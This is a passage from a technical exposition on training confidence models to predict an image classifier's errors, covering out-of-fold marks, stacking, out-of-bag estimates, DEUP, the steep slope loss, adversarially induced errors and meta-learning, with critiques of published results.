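Some calibrators make the ranking worse. Histogram binning gives all answers within a range of scores the same confidence, which erases their order. Rabanser and Papernot cite experiments by Le-Coz and colleagues (2024) in which histogram binning and vector scaling consistently lowered AUROC. Isotonic regression never reverses the order of two answers, but it can create ties, and the scikit-learn guide recommends Platt scaling when AUROC must stay exactly the same. ECE doesn't reveal this damage. In *CalArena*, Berta and colleagues found that binning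 methods did well on ECE while often making the Brier score worse.

These limits matter for the choice of data because training images can put answers in the wrong order. Suppose new images come in three kinds. Typical images are easy. Ambiguous ones are hard even after training. Rare ones are images that the classifier can memorise but can't generalise from:

| | Typical | Ambiguous | Rare |
|---|---|---|---|
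| Number of new images | 8,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Accuracy on training images | 99.9% | 95.0% | 99.5% |
| Accuracy on new images | 98% | 85% | 60% |
| Errors on new images | 160 | 150 | 400 |

A confidence model trained on the classifier's training images assigns higher confidence to rare images than to ambiguous ones. If people check the 1,000 answers with the lowest confidence, they check the ambiguous images and find 150 of the 710 errors. With the correct ranking, they would check the rare images instead and find 400.

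Platt scaling on held-out data wouldn't change which answers they check. Isotonic regression would give both kinds their combined accuracy, 0.725, because the held-out accuracies contradict the confidence model's order. ECE would then be zero, but the people would be checking 1,000 images drawn at random from the two kinds and would find about 275 errors. A long flat stretch in an isotonic fit is therefore worth investigating. It may come from noise in a small held-out set or from a confidence model that has learned the wrong order.

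In the example, a confidence of 0.725 is correct on average across ambiguous and rare images but wrong for each kind, so calibration over all answers together is a weaker requirement than calibration within each kind. Multicalibration is stricter and requires confidence to match accuracy within many subgroups as well as overall. Here it requires 0.85 for ambiguous images and 0.60 for rare ones, which also puts them in the right order. To learn those values, a confidence model needs realistic errors from both kinds of image and features that tell the two kinds apart, so the small held-out set that was enough for a shift may be too small.

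Rabanser and Papernot propose a test based on a proof by Gollakota and colleagues (2025) that strong multicalibration is equivalent to a model's ability to predict its own loss accurately. The test is whether a second model can identify the classifier's mistakes better than the classifier's own confidence does. If none can, the confidence ranking has little room for improvement.

Whether a second model improves on MCP's ranking can depend on the data it was trained on. On the MNIST MLP, ConfidNet did worse than MCP when trained on held-out images and much better when trained on the classifier's own training data. An engineer who had tried only the held-out version might have concluded that MCP's ranking was close to the best possible.

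## Can every training example yield an out-of-sample error?

With out-of-fold prediction, the engineer doesn't have to divide the labelled images between the classifier and the confidence model. The engineer trains temporary copies of the classifier, each without a different part of the data, and marks each copy's predictions on its left-out part as right or wrong. The confidence model trains on those marks, and the final classifier still trains on all the images.

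### The procedure

1. Shuffle the training set and split it into K equal parts, called folds.
2. For each fold, train a copy of the classifier from scratch on the other K − 1 folds.
3. Run that copy on the fold it didn't see. For each image, record what the confidence model will receive as input, such as the copy's class probabilities, and whether the copy was right (or its TCP).
4. Train the confidence model on the records from all K folds together.
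5. Train the final classifier on the whole training set, freeze it, and use the confidence model to judge its answers.

With 50,000 images and K = 5, each copy is trained on 40,000 images and supplies marks for the other 10,000. Suppose again that a classifier trained on all 50,000 images gets 7.5% of new images wrong, and that its learning curve has an exponent of 0.309. A copy trained on 40,000 then gets about 8.0% wrong, so the five copies make about 4,020 out-of-sample errors. A held-out set of 10,000 images would supply only about 800, and the final classifier would have an error rate of about 8.0% instead of 7.5%.

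The price is computing time. The engineer trains six classifiers instead of one, although each copy sees only four fifths of the data. If training time is proportional to the number of images, K copies cost as much as K − 1 full training runs, and the final classifier adds one more:

| K | Images per copy | Error rate of the copies | Out-of-sample errors | Cost in full training runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
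| 2 | 25,000 | 9.3% | 4,650 | 2 |
| 5 | 40,000 | 8.0% | 4,020 | 5 |
| 10 | 45,000 | 7.7% | 3,870 | 10 |
| 20 | 47,500 | 7.6% | 3,810 | 20 |

The extreme case is leave-one-out, where each copy trains on all the images but one. This would require 50,000 copies here, and their error rate would be barely closer to 7.5% than with K = 20.

A random split can go wrong when images come in groups, such as consecutive frames of one video or several scans of one patient, because near-duplicates end up in different folds. A copy of the classifier is then tested on images almost identical to some it was trained on, so its errors on them are much like in-sample errors. Keeping each group within one fold prevents this.

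### Stacking, Platt scaling and parsers

The general scheme comes from Wolpert's *Stacked Generalization* (1992), in which a second model learns from a first model's guesses about examples left out of its training. Stacking is best known for combining several models, but Wolpert also described a version for a single model that comes close to a confidence model. This version leaves out one example at a time, trains the first model on the rest, and records its error on the missing example. The second model learns to predict that error from the input and from the direction and distance to the nearest training example. The first model then trains on all the examples. For each new input, the procedure subtracts half of the predicted error from the first model's guess, a fraction Wolpert chose "just to be conservative".

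In Wolpert's test, the first model connected the training points on a curve. Over 1,000 random cubic curves with 100 training points each, the squared error without the correction was on average 1.93 times the squared error with it. Curves built from sine and exponential functions gave a ratio of 2.02. These were easy problems, with one input and no noise, so the errors followed a regular pattern that the second model could learn, whereas a classifier's errors on photographs are less regular.

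Wolpert called the choice of inputs for the second model a "black art". For classification, *Issues in Stacked Generalization* found that stacking worked best when the second model received the first models' confidence and not just their predicted classes. That study combined three kinds of learning algorithm and didn't predict errors, but its finding is a reason to record all the class probabilities in step 3.

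The same remedy works for Platt scaling. *Probabilistic Outputs for Support Vector Machines and Comparisons to Regularized Likelihood Methods* uses three-fold cross-validation, which splits the data into three parts, trains a support vector machine on each pair of parts, and uses it to score the remaining part. The machine-learning toolbox Spider also uses three folds by default. Leave-one-out cross-validation would work too but takes a lot of computation.

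The scikit-learn library offers two versions of this procedure. One pools the out-of-fold scores, fits a single calibrator to them and retrains the classifier on all the data, as in the five steps above. The other keeps all K copies of the classifier, fits a calibrator for each on the fold left out of its training, and averages their calibrated probabilities.

Language researchers had the same problem with parsers, programs that work out the grammatical structure of a sentence. A parser can propose several structures, and a second model called a reranker picks one. Johnson (2004), in *Probabilistic parsing with a wide variety of features*, explains that the reranker should learn the parser's common mistakes, but that the parser does much better on its own training text than on other text. If the finished parser parsed its own training text, the reranker would therefore learn from mistakes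 that aren't typical of the parser's performance on new text. Johnson divided the training text into ten sections and used cross-validation, so that the reranker learned only from sentences the parser hadn't trained on.

Charniak and Johnson (2005), in *Coarse-to-fine n-best parsing and MaxEnt discriminative reranking*, used this kind of scheme with up to 50 candidate parses per sentence. Reranking raised the F-score, which combines precision and recall, from 89.7% to 91.0%; always picking the best candidate would have given 96.8%. The gain comes from reranking as a whole, so it doesn't show how much worse a reranker trained on in-sample parses would have been.

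### Random forests

A random forest is a classifier made of many decision trees that vote on the answer. It provides out-of-sample marks without any extra training. Each tree learns from a random sample of the training set, drawn with replacement until it is as large as the original. Some examples appear several times and others not at all. With N examples, the chance that a given one is missing from a tree's sample is

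(1 − 1/N)^N ≈ 1/e ≈ 0.37.

In a random forest, about a third of the trees are trained without a given example. Breiman (2001), in *Random Forests*, classifies each example using only the votes of those trees and calls the result the out-of-bag classifier. Breiman cites earlier experiments in which its error rate estimated error as accurately as a test set the same size as the training set. With many trees, this is essentially leave-one-out cross-validation, as R4DS's *Out-of-bag error estimation* notes, because the trees trained without an example were trained on samples of all the others.

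The out-of-bag classifier for each example uses only about a third of the forest's trees. A forest gets more accurate as it grows, so out-of-bag marks slightly overstate the full forest's error rate on new data. Breiman solves this by adding more trees after the error rate has levelled off.

Adding trees also helps a confidence model whose input is the share of votes. Suppose 70% of all possible trees would vote for the chosen class. With 100 trees, about 37 vote on a training example, and their share has a standard deviation of about 0.075. All 100 vote on a new example, which lowers the standard deviation to 0.046. The confidence model would therefore learn from noisier inputs than it later receives. With 1,000 trees, the standard deviations fall to 0.024 and 0.014, and the difference hardly matters.

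The same method works for a group of neural networks that vote, but it has greater drawbacks. Each network would see only about 63% of the images, which would raise its own error rate by about 15% at a scaling exponent of 0.309. With ten networks, about 1% of the images would be in every network's training data, so they would have no out-of-sample prediction. Users would also have to run all ten networks for every answer.

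### Marking new examples before training on them

*DEUP* (Direct Epistemic Uncertainty Prediction; Lahlou, Jain and colleagues, 2021) trains an error predictor entirely on this principle. The predictor estimates the main model's loss on each input instead of whether its answer is right. With log loss, this target is −log(TCP), so it is closely related to what ConfidNet learns.

DEUP then subtracts an estimate of the loss that no model could avoid, such as the loss on a photograph too blurred for anyone to recognise. The remainder is epistemic uncertainty, the part of the loss that comes from the model's lack of knowledge, which is useful for deciding which examples to label next. The subtraction would hurt failure detection, because it removes the loss on the blurred photograph, which the classifier is still likely to get wrong. The error predictor's output before the subtraction is therefore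 the better confidence score for failure detection.

Lahlou and colleagues warn that an error predictor trained on in-sample errors will generalise poorly and usually underestimate uncertainty. They make the same criticism of an earlier loss-prediction module by Yoo and Kweon. Their own method, DEUP, uses a held-out set if one is available, but it is mainly for settings where labelled data arrive gradually, and there it doesn't need one. Whenever new labelled examples arrive, the current model predicts them first, and DEUP stores the losses for the error predictor. It then adds the examples to the training set and retrains the model, so every new example is used to train both models.

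An engineer whose training set grows from 10,000 to 50,000 images in steps of 10,000 could do the same. On the learning curve above, the successive classifiers would get 12.3%, 10.0%, 8.8% and 8.0% of the new images wrong, or about 3,900 errors in total. The engineer would have trained these classifiers anyway. But the average error rate among the marks would be 9.8%, compared with 7.5% for the final classifier, because the early marks come from much weaker versions of it. If the engineer had chosen images to label because the classifier was unsure about them, the marks would also overrepresent difficult images.

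DEUP deals with the first of these problems by telling the error predictor about the training data behind each mark. It can receive up to four inputs:

- the example itself
- a density estimate, which is high when the training set contains many similar examples
- a variance estimate, which measures how much a model's predictions could vary given the training data
- a "seen" bit, which shows whether the example was in the training set

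An error from an early model is then paired with a low density or a high variance, so the error predictor can learn that errors become rarer as the training data become denser. The seen bit also lets it learn from in-sample errors without mistaking them for out-of-sample ones. For new examples, the bit is always set to "not seen".

At the start there are no new examples to learn from, so DEUP can fill the error predictor's dataset with a procedure like K-fold cross-validation. The procedure splits the initial data into K random parts, trains on K − 1 of them and records the losses on the remaining part, then repeats with new random splits until it has enough records.

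### DEUP's results

For CIFAR-10, Lahlou and colleagues split the images into five folds by class. They trained each copy of the classifier on eight of the ten classes and used images of the other two as unfamiliar examples. They then retrained the classifier and the density and variance estimators on the whole training set. A complete run took 1.5 to 2 days on one GPU.

They tested whether the predicted uncertainty put images from SVHN, the collection of house numbers, in the order of the classifier's actual loss on them. The measure was rank correlation, where 1 is the correct order and 0 is no relation. With a ResNet-18 as the classifier, DEUP scored 0.426. An ensemble of five networks scored 0.381, and DUE, the method that supplied DEUP's variance estimate, scored 0.378. These are the results with different inputs for the error predictor:

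| Inputs | ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Image only | 0.352 | 0.376 |
| Image, density, variance | 0.382 | 0.397 |
| Variance, seen bit | 0.401 | 0.419 |
| Density, seen bit | 0.403 | 0.421 |
| Density, variance | 0.419 | 0.447 |
| Density, variance, seen bit | 0.426 | 0.465 |

The image alone was the worst input, and adding it to density and variance made the result worse. The error predictor also overfitted when it received the example itself in a ten-dimensional optimisation problem, but the example helped in a one-dimensional problem. The seen bit's contribution is within the noise for ResNet-18 and clearer for ResNet-50.

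These ablations vary the inputs, not the source of the errors, so they don't measure how much worse DEUP would have been with in-sample errors. The test also concerns images from another dataset, not ordinary mistakes on new CIFAR-10 images. Splitting by class suits that purpose but wouldn't suit a confidence model trained on right/wrong marks. A copy trained without dogs gets practically every dog wrong, so nearly all 50,000 out-of-fold marks would be "wrong". For ordinary failure detection, every copy should be trained on all the classes.

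In a second experiment, a network predicted how well pairs of cancer drugs work together, and each method gave an interval that should have contained the true value 68% of the time. DEUP learned to predict from about 280 drug pairs and to estimate its errors from another 280. Its intervals contained the true value for 36% of test pairs, compared with 11% to 15% for three other methods. DEUP was therefore the least overconfident, but using out-of-sample errors did not make it well calibrated.

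### The copies are not the final classifier

Out-of-fold marks record the performance of temporary copies of the classifier that were trained on less data. The copies make more errors than the final classifier, so a confidence model trained on their marks will be slightly too cautious. With K = 5, it underestimates the odds of being right by about 7% on average, so an answer that deserves a confidence of 0.90 gets about 0.89. With K = 2, it underestimates the odds by about 21%, and the same answer gets 0.88. Both errors are small compared with those from a heavily fitted training set, and they are safer because they make the model underconfident rather than overconfident.

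The copies can also fail on different images from the final classifier, even if they fail equally often, because networks that start from different random weights don't all make the same mistakes. The confidence model learns which images are difficult for networks of this kind and which output probabilities tend to accompany errors. If the final classifier has a weakness that none of the copies had, the out-of-fold marks won't reveal it. A few hundred held-out images would at least show whether the accuracy estimated from the copies holds for the final classifier, and the engineer could use them to recalibrate the confidence model.

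The procedure also assumes that the engineer can repeat the classifier's training. Someone who has downloaded a finished classifier without its training data or exact training recipe can't do this.

### Inner features do not line up

ConfidNet takes the classifier's penultimate layer as input, which is a problem for out-of-fold training because the units in that layer may not correspond across separately trained classifiers. Swapping two units along with all their connections doesn't change a network's outputs, so a layer with 512 units has 512 × 511 × … × 1 equivalent orderings, and nothing makes separately trained networks converge on the same one. The networks may also divide information between units in different ways. Unit 17 might respond to fur in one network and to wheels in another.

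With K = 5, a ConfidNet trained on the copies' features would have to learn from five unrelated feature sets at once. It would then have to estimate the final classifier's confidence from a sixth set that it wasn't trained on.

The confidence model therefore needs inputs that mean the same thing for every copy of the classifier. The class probabilities qualify, since the third one is always the probability of the third class. The classifier's own input also qualifies, although DEUP's results show that a confidence model can overfit to it. The parser reranker's features qualify because they are properties of the candidate structure and mean the same thing whichever parser proposed it. For example, one feature counts how often a phrase headed by "eat" has a complement headed by "pizza".

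An engineer who wants richer features has a few options:

- **A shared feature extractor.** A separate network, trained on other data and then frozen, can describe every image in the same way for all the copies. Its features don't reveal what happened inside the classifier, but they may reveal which kinds of image are difficult.
- **Disagreement within an ensemble.** The engineer trains several networks for each fold and records how much their answers differ. With three networks per fold and three final ones, the cost triples.
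- **Keeping the copies.** Each of the five copies gets its own ConfidNet, trained on the fold that copy didn't see, and the system averages the copies' answers and confidence scores. The features then always match. But each ConfidNet has only about 800 errors to learn from, and every answer requires running five classifiers. The averaged answer will also tend to be right more often than a single copy's, so the averaged confidence may be too low.

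With the first two options, the engineer can still use a single final classifier. Using only the class probabilities is simpler but gives up the information in the inner layers. That information helped Chen and colleagues' meta-models only when many labels were wrong.

### Estimating the marks without retraining

For some models, a formula gives the leave-one-out errors from a single training run. In ordinary linear regression, the result is exact:

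leave-one-out error = r / (1 − h).

Here r is the model's error on a training example, and h is that example's leverage, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how strongly the example's own label affects the model's prediction for that example. An example with an in-sample error of 0.1 and a leverage of 0.8 has a leave-one-out error of 0.5. The leverages add up to the number of weights in the model. With 513 weights and 50,000 examples, the average leverage is about 0.01, so in-sample errors are typically about 1% too small. With 1,000 examples, the average leverage is 0.51, and leave-one-out errors are roughly twice the in-sample errors.

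Many image classifiers consist of a frozen feature extractor and a single trained layer on top. If the extractor was not trained on the same images, only the top layer can have memorised them, and approximate versions of the formula, adapted to classifiers, can correct the training errors for this. If there are far more images than trained weights, even the uncorrected training errors should be fairly close to out-of-sample errors.

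The shortcut fails when the whole network has trained on the images. Suppose the features have collapsed, so that all 5,000 training images of dogs have the same values in the penultimate layer. Removing one image from the top layer's training leaves 4,999 others at the same point, so the top layer still predicts "dog" for the removed image. That prediction is still marked "right" because the lower layers were trained with the image's label, which placed it among the dogs.

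Estimating the effect on all the weights requires a more general approximation. If w stands for the trained weights, g for the slope of the loss on the missing example, and H for the curvature of the total training loss, then the weights without that example are roughly

w + H⁻¹ g.

This is a single step towards the minimum that training would have reached without the example. For support vector machines and Gaussian processes, which are easier to analyse than neural networks, leave-one-out approximations can be very accurate. For a deep network the step is harder to trust:

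- It assumes that training reached a minimum, whereas engineers often stop early. A deep network also has many minima, and retraining might end in a different one.
- H has one entry for every pair of weights. A ResNet-18 has about 11 million weights, so H has more than 100 trillion entries, and any practical method has to simplify it drastically.
- When the network gives the correct class a probability close to 1, both g and the example's contribution to H are close to zero. The calculation then comes close to dividing zero by zero. The usual remedy adds a constant to H, which keeps the step finite but also makes it tiny. The estimated weights are then almost the same as w, and the mark is again "right".

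The last problem is worst for classifiers that have fitted their training data closely, which are the ones that most need out-of-sample marks.

An engineer can test any such approximation by training one copy of the classifier without 10,000 of the images and checking which of them it gets wrong. This takes less compute than a full training run. The copy will make somewhat more errors than true leave-one-out would, because it lacks all 10,000 images at once. But if the approximation predicts correct answers on nearly all 10,000 and the copy gets 800 wrong, the approximation is no use for training a confidence model. The engineer can then use the copy as the first fold of cross-validation.

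## Can the training set be made to yield more useful errors?

An engineer who can't retrain the classifier for out-of-fold predictions, or doesn't want to hold images back, may still be able to get more out of the classifier's own training images. Researchers have tried changing what the confidence model learns to predict, giving errors more weight, altering images to create new errors, and simulating changes in the data during training. Most of these methods address the shortage of errors, and few address the harder problem that training errors are atypical.

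Getting more useful errors from the training set is worth the effort, at least when the classifier still makes some errors on it. In one version of their 2020 paper, Corbière and colleagues averaged five runs of ConfidNet for each data source, whereas the 2019 comparison used single runs. On SVHN, the lead in AUPR-Error from using the training set grows to 5.5 points (48.64% against 43.15%). On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the two versions are still within a point of each other.

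### A finer target

TCP distinguishes close calls from easy images even when the classifier gets both right, while right/wrong labels give both a 1. On CIFAR-10, the classifier was right on about 44,400 of 45,000 training images, so nearly all the right/wrong labels were 1.

Corbière and colleagues trained ConfidNet on TCP and compared it with three losses that use right/wrong labels. Cross-entropy is −log of the probability that the model gives to the correct label. Focal loss is a version of cross-entropy that reduces the weight of examples the model already handles well. A ranking loss penalises wrong answers that score above right ones in the same batch. These are the AUPR-Error scores, with MCP for comparison:

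| AUPR-Error (%) | SVHN | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| MCP | 48.18 | 45.36 |
| TCP | 50.72 | 49.94 |
| Cross-entropy | 50.00 | 47.95 |
| Focal loss | 49.96 | 47.76 |
| Ranking loss | 48.11 | 44.04 |

Judging by the spread of ConfidNet's five-run results, TCP's two-point lead over cross-entropy on CIFAR-10 is about two and a half times the expected noise, while its lead on SVHN is within the noise. The ranking loss did worse than MCP, although its objective is closest to what AUPR-Error measures. This may be partly because the ranking loss provides no training signal on a batch without errors. With a training error rate of 1.3%, about 18% of batches of 128 images would contain no errors, and the others would contain about two on average.

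TCP equals MCP when the classifier is right, so the confidence model can learn anything beyond MCP only from the roughly 590 errors. Changing the target to TCP doesn't make those errors more typical.

### Giving errors more weight

Another remedy for scarce errors is to count each one several times. If every error has weight w in the cross-entropy loss, the best score for features f has the odds

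P(right | f) / (w × P(wrong | f)).

This divides all the odds by w. With unlimited data, weighting would therefore make every confidence too low and leave the ranking unchanged. It can improve the ranking only if it helps a network with limited data and training time learn more from the errors.

Weighting errors more heavily has had discouraging results. Corbière and colleagues found small improvements with right/wrong labels and none with TCP. In *Improving the Reliability for Confidence Estimation*, Qu, Li and colleagues (2022) also tested weighting with TCP, along with resampling, which shows the errors to the model more often. On CIFAR-10, AUPR-Error was 49.94% without either method, 49.77% with weighting and 49.81% with resampling. On MNIST, it fell from 45.89% to 31.67% with weighting and 33.57% with resampling, both below MCP's 35.05%. The MNIST classifier made fewer than 600 training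 errors, and ConfidNet may have memorised them because training emphasised them so heavily.

### The steep slope loss

Luo, Wong and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Predict Trustworthiness with Steep Slope Loss*, trained failure predictors on ImageNet's 1.2 million training images and tested them on its 50,000 validation images. One classifier was a vision transformer (ViT), which processes an image as a sequence of patches and was right on 83.90% of validation images. The other was a ResNet-50, which was right on 68.72%. Each failure predictor started as a copy of one of these classifiers, with a new final layer that outputs a single number z. It accepts the classifier's answer if z is above zero, which corresponds to a confidence above 0.5.

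A ViT confidence model trained with cross-entropy labeled 99.99% of the ViT classifier's right answers as right, but only 0.02% of its wrong answers as wrong. Its AUROC was 51.62%, where 50% is chance.

The researchers' remedy was a new loss. It first squeezes z into a number between −1 and 1, s = z/(1 + |z|). The losses are then

- for a right answer: e^(−a×s) − e^(−a)
- for a wrong answer: e^(b×s) − e^(−b).

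(The paper's printed formula has the signs in front of s reversed, but its text describes the version above.) With a = 1 and b = 3, the values used for the ViT predictor, the loss is at most about 2.4 for a right answer and about 20 for a wrong one, so errors count for more. Unlike cross-entropy, both losses have an upper limit, so a few mislabelled images should have less influence on training. That could help with untypical errors, but Luo and colleagues didn't test it.

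With this loss, the ViT predictor caught 38.27% of the ViT classifier's errors and accepted 87.52% of its right answers. AUROC improved for every pairing of predictor and classifier:

| AUROC (%) | Cross-entropy | TCP | Steep slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT judging ViT | 51.62 | 60.14 | 73.68 |
| ViT judging ResNet-50 | 51.24 | 66.23 | 74.31 |
| ResNet-50 judging ViT | 53.43 | 55.55 | 64.34 |
| ResNet-50 judging ResNet-50 | 52.36 | 62.73 | 67.92 |

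AUROC is the fairer measure here because the share of errors caught depends on the threshold. With TCP as the target, Luo and colleagues counted an error as caught only if its score was below 1/K, which is 0.001 for ImageNet's thousand classes and 0.1 for CIFAR-10's ten. On CIFAR-10, the TCP model caught 0.00% of errors, but its AUROC was 92.12%, so it usually scored errors lower than correct predictions.

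### Were there too few errors on ImageNet?

Luo and colleagues blame the dominance of right answers in the training data, together with the difficulty of telling right and wrong answers apart on complex images. They also tried weighting errors in the cross-entropy loss, with ViT for both models:

| Weight of each error | Right answers accepted | Errors caught | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.99% | 0.02% | 51.62% |
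| 5 | 97.86% | 2.98% | 52.09% |
| 10 | 46.04% | 55.52% | 51.48% |
| 15 | 5.06% | 94.52% | 50.77% |
| 20 | 0.26% | 99.52% | 51.53% |

The formula for weighted odds predicts this pattern. Greater weight lowers all the scores together, so the predictor goes from accepting almost everything to rejecting almost everything, while its ranking stays close to chance.

The table also gives a rough idea of how many training errors there were. A typical score crosses 0.5 at a weight of about 10, which suggests that the classifier's odds of being right on training images were about 10 to 1. It would then have been right on about 91% of them and wrong on about 110,000. That is a small share of the training data but still a large number, so a shortage of errors is unlikely to explain a ranking this poor.

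Another result suggests that the training procedure may have left the cross-entropy baseline much weaker than it needed to be. A "class-balanced" cross-entropy, which gives each group of n examples a weight proportional to (1 − β)/(1 − βⁿ), reached an AUROC of 65.56%. Luo and colleagues set β to 0.999. For groups of 110,000 and more than a million, βⁿ is practically zero, so both groups get the same weight. If the method instead counted examples within each batch of 40, the errors would get roughly ten times the weight, which the table above shows to be useless. Neither weighting explains a gain of 14 points, so some other difference in training probably does. Luo and colleagues trained all the predictors for only one pass through the data, with settings they had tuned for cross-entropy and focal loss.

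The ImageNet comparison also has no MCP baseline. MCP's AUROC was 85.67% for Corbière and colleagues' CIFAR-100 classifier, so the 73.68% on ImageNet may well be lower than the AUROC from the classifier's own probabilities. Nor does the comparison include a confidence model trained on held-out data, although half of the validation images would have supplied about 4,000 realistic errors from the ViT classifier and left the other half for testing.

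On smaller datasets, the steep slope loss had no consistent advantage over TCP. When Luo and colleagues fine-tuned ConfidNet with each, the steep slope loss gave a slightly higher AUPR-Error on CIFAR-10 (50.28%, against 49.89% for TCP) but a lower one on MNIST (40.86%, against 45.88%).

### An AUPR-Error that is too low

The ImageNet results for the ViT classifier are inconsistent, because the steep slope predictor's AUPR-Error is 10.26%, below the chance level of 16.1%, although its AUROC is well above chance.

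These two numbers can't describe the same ranking. Let e be the error rate, and let x(r) be the share of right answers that have been flagged by the time a share r of the errors has been found. Precision at that point is e×r / (e×r + (1 − e)×x(r)), and the average of x(r) over all r is 1 − AUROC. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives a lower limit:

AUPR-Error ≥ (4/9) / (1/2 + (1 − e)/e × (1 − AUROC)).

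With e = 0.161 and an AUROC of 0.7368, AUPR-Error has to be at least 24%.

The AUPR-Error values are probably low because the calculation treated the most confident answers as the most likely errors. Luo and colleagues describe the scores of right and wrong answers as roughly bell-shaped. For two bell curves of equal width and an AUROC of 73.68%, AUPR-Error would be about 37% in the correct order and 10.3% in reverse order, and the second figure almost exactly matches the published one. AUPR-Error depends only on the order of the scores, so the predictor's willingness to reject answers, which Luo and colleagues give as the reason, can't explain the low values. The steep slope loss therefore probably had the best AUPR-Error on ImageNet, not the worst.

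### Making new errors

When the classifier makes almost no training errors, there are too few for weighting to help. The engineer can create more by altering training images until the classifier gets them wrong. The true labels are still known, so marking the new predictions as right or wrong takes only computing time.

The mildest way is data augmentation, which makes random changes such as cropping or flipping an image. DeVries and Taylor (2018), in *Learning Confidence for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Neural Networks*, used it to stop a classifier from running out of errors. They trained the classifier and its confidence score c together. During training, the network can get a hint about the correct answer in exchange for a penalty:

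adjusted probabilities = c × the network's probabilities + (1 − c) × the correct answer

loss = −log(adjusted probability of the correct class) − λ × log(c).

A low confidence c brings a large hint and a large penalty, so it reduces the loss only when the network would otherwise be wrong. The method adjusts the penalty's weight, λ, during training to keep the average of −log(c) near a fixed budget, such as 0.3. Once the network classifies every training image correctly, hints are no longer necessary, but meeting the budget still requires some. DeVries and Taylor found that the network then gives low confidence to images that should be easy to classify.

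DeVries and Taylor combined cropping and flipping with Cutout, which masks random regions of an image, to keep some training images difficult. They don't compare training with and without these changes, so the gain is unknown. Their classifier also learns alongside the confidence score, whereas a frozen classifier can only be marked right or wrong on the altered images. Corbière and colleagues already trained ConfidNet on mildly altered images, and they suggest more aggressive augmentation as future work.

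An adversarial attack produces errors more reliably. It changes each pixel slightly in the direction that most increases the classifier's loss. Besnier, Bursuc and colleagues (2021), in *Triggering Failures*, used such attacks to train ObsNet, a confidence model for networks that label every pixel of a street scene. ObsNet receives the image and the frozen network's inner features, and predicts for each pixel whether the network's label is wrong. For each training image x with correct labels y, the procedure is:

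1. Choose a region of random shape.
2. Compute how a small change in each pixel would affect the network's loss.
3. Alter only the pixels in that region: new x = x + ε × sign(slope of the loss at x).
4. Run the frozen network on the altered image and train ObsNet to predict where it is wrong.

The attack used a step size ε of 0.02 for CamVid. Because it uses only the sign of the gradient, it can work even on images the network has fitted so closely that the gradient is tiny. Besnier and colleagues point out that the attack can produce enough errors to balance the correct predictions, however accurate the network is.

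Their main aim was to detect unfamiliar objects, so they pasted animals into CamVid's test images. The supplement to *Triggering Failures* compares attacks on different regions:

| Region altered in training | AUROC for unfamiliar objects (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 89.1 |
| Scattered pixels | 89.2 |
| Whole image | 89.5 |
| A square | 90.1 |
| All pixels of one class | 90.3 |
| A random shape | 90.9 |

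Altering randomly shaped regions of the image raised the score by 1.8 points, while altering the whole image or scattered pixels raised it little. The researchers think location and shape matter because a compact altered region resembles an unknown object. ObsNet's design mattered more than the attacks. Without any attacks, a smaller version modelled on ConfidNet scored 85.3%, 3.8 points below the full ObsNet.

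For ordinary errors on CamVid, ObsNet trained with attacks had an AUROC of 90.3%, compared with 88.6% for ConfidNet and 84.4% for MCP. The supplement has no result for ObsNet without attacks on this task, so the gain could come entirely from ObsNet's design rather than from the attacks.

### Do made errors resemble real ones?

When an engineer deliberately causes the classifier to make errors on training data, the confidence model may learn to recognise the cause instead of the error. For example, if the engineer blurs images until the classifier fails, the confidence model can do well in training by giving blurred images low confidence. That is useful if new images are sometimes blurred, but it doesn't help the confidence model detect errors on sharp images, such as a clear photograph of a wolf that the classifier labels as a dog.

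ObsNet did learn to recognise attacks. When Besnier and colleagues attacked square regions of the test images, its AUROC was 91.4%, compared with 86.8% for ConfidNet. This is useful as a defence, but ObsNet may have learned partly to detect the alterations themselves. None of these experiments directly compares deliberately induced errors with a classifier's ordinary errors on new images.

An engineer with a small held-out set can make that comparison by training a simple model to tell artificially produced errors from real held-out errors, using the same inputs as the confidence model. An AUROC close to 0.5 would mean that the two kinds look alike. A more decisive test is to train the confidence model with and without the artificially produced errors and measure both versions on held-out images. With 400 real errors among 5,000 images, an AUROC near 0.90 has a standard error of about 0.01.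 Comparing two models on the same images is usually more precise than that, so the test could detect a gain as large as ObsNet's.

An engineer who creates errors on the training data also sets the classifier's success rate there. If half of the classifier's answers are marked "wrong" in that data but it is right on 92% of new images, the confidence values will probably be far too low. They need recalibration on real held-out images before anyone reads them as probabilities.

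### Virtual training and testing sets

Qu and colleagues kept the classifier's ordinary training errors and changed how the confidence model learns from them. Their method belongs to meta-learning, in which a model practises adapting to new conditions during training. Each update uses two batches from the classifier's training set, a "virtual training set" and a "virtual testing set", which differ on purpose. With φ for the confidence model's weights, an update has three steps:

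1. Take a trial step on the virtual training set: φ′ = φ − α × g, where g is the slope of the loss on that set.
2. Measure the loss of φ′ on the virtual testing set.
3. Return to φ and update it to reduce the virtual training loss of φ plus the virtual testing loss of φ′.

For a small α, the virtual testing loss of φ′ is roughly

testing loss of φ − α × (g · h),

where h is the slope of the testing loss. The product g · h is large when the same change in the weights would reduce both losses. The method therefore favours patterns that hold in both batches over patterns that hold in only one.

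The batches differ in one of two ways at each update. In odd-numbered updates, the method picks the share of right answers in the virtual testing set at random, between 0% and 100%. In even-numbered updates, the method groups images by visual style, using statistics from the confidence model's inner layers, and draws the two batches from different groups.

The gains on small datasets were slight. AUPR-Error with TCP rose from 45.89% to 47.05% on MNIST and from 49.94% to 50.30% on CIFAR-10. Both gains are smaller than the standard deviation of ConfidNet's own scores over five runs. On ImageNet, adding the method to the steep slope loss raised AUROC from 73.68% to 78.60%, a much larger improvement, though again without an MCP baseline. (The AUPR-Error of 10.33% that accompanies it is too low for that AUROC, as before.)

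Qu and colleagues also tested confidence prediction for a network that estimates distances from single photographs. On Cityscapes street scenes, AUROC rose from 0.849 to 0.933. Adding the losses on the two batches without the trial step raised it only to 0.867, so most of the gain came from the trial step.

The method can't remove the optimism that comes from training the confidence model on the classifier's own training images, because the classifier has learned from both batches. If the classifier has memorised rare images that it would otherwise get wrong, nearly all of them are marked "right" in both batches, so the confidence model learns to trust such images however the method draws the batches. Varying the share of right answers prepares the confidence model for a different success rate, but not for different kinds of error. The method also needs some errors to draw from, and a classifier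 that has fitted its training set completely makes none on it.

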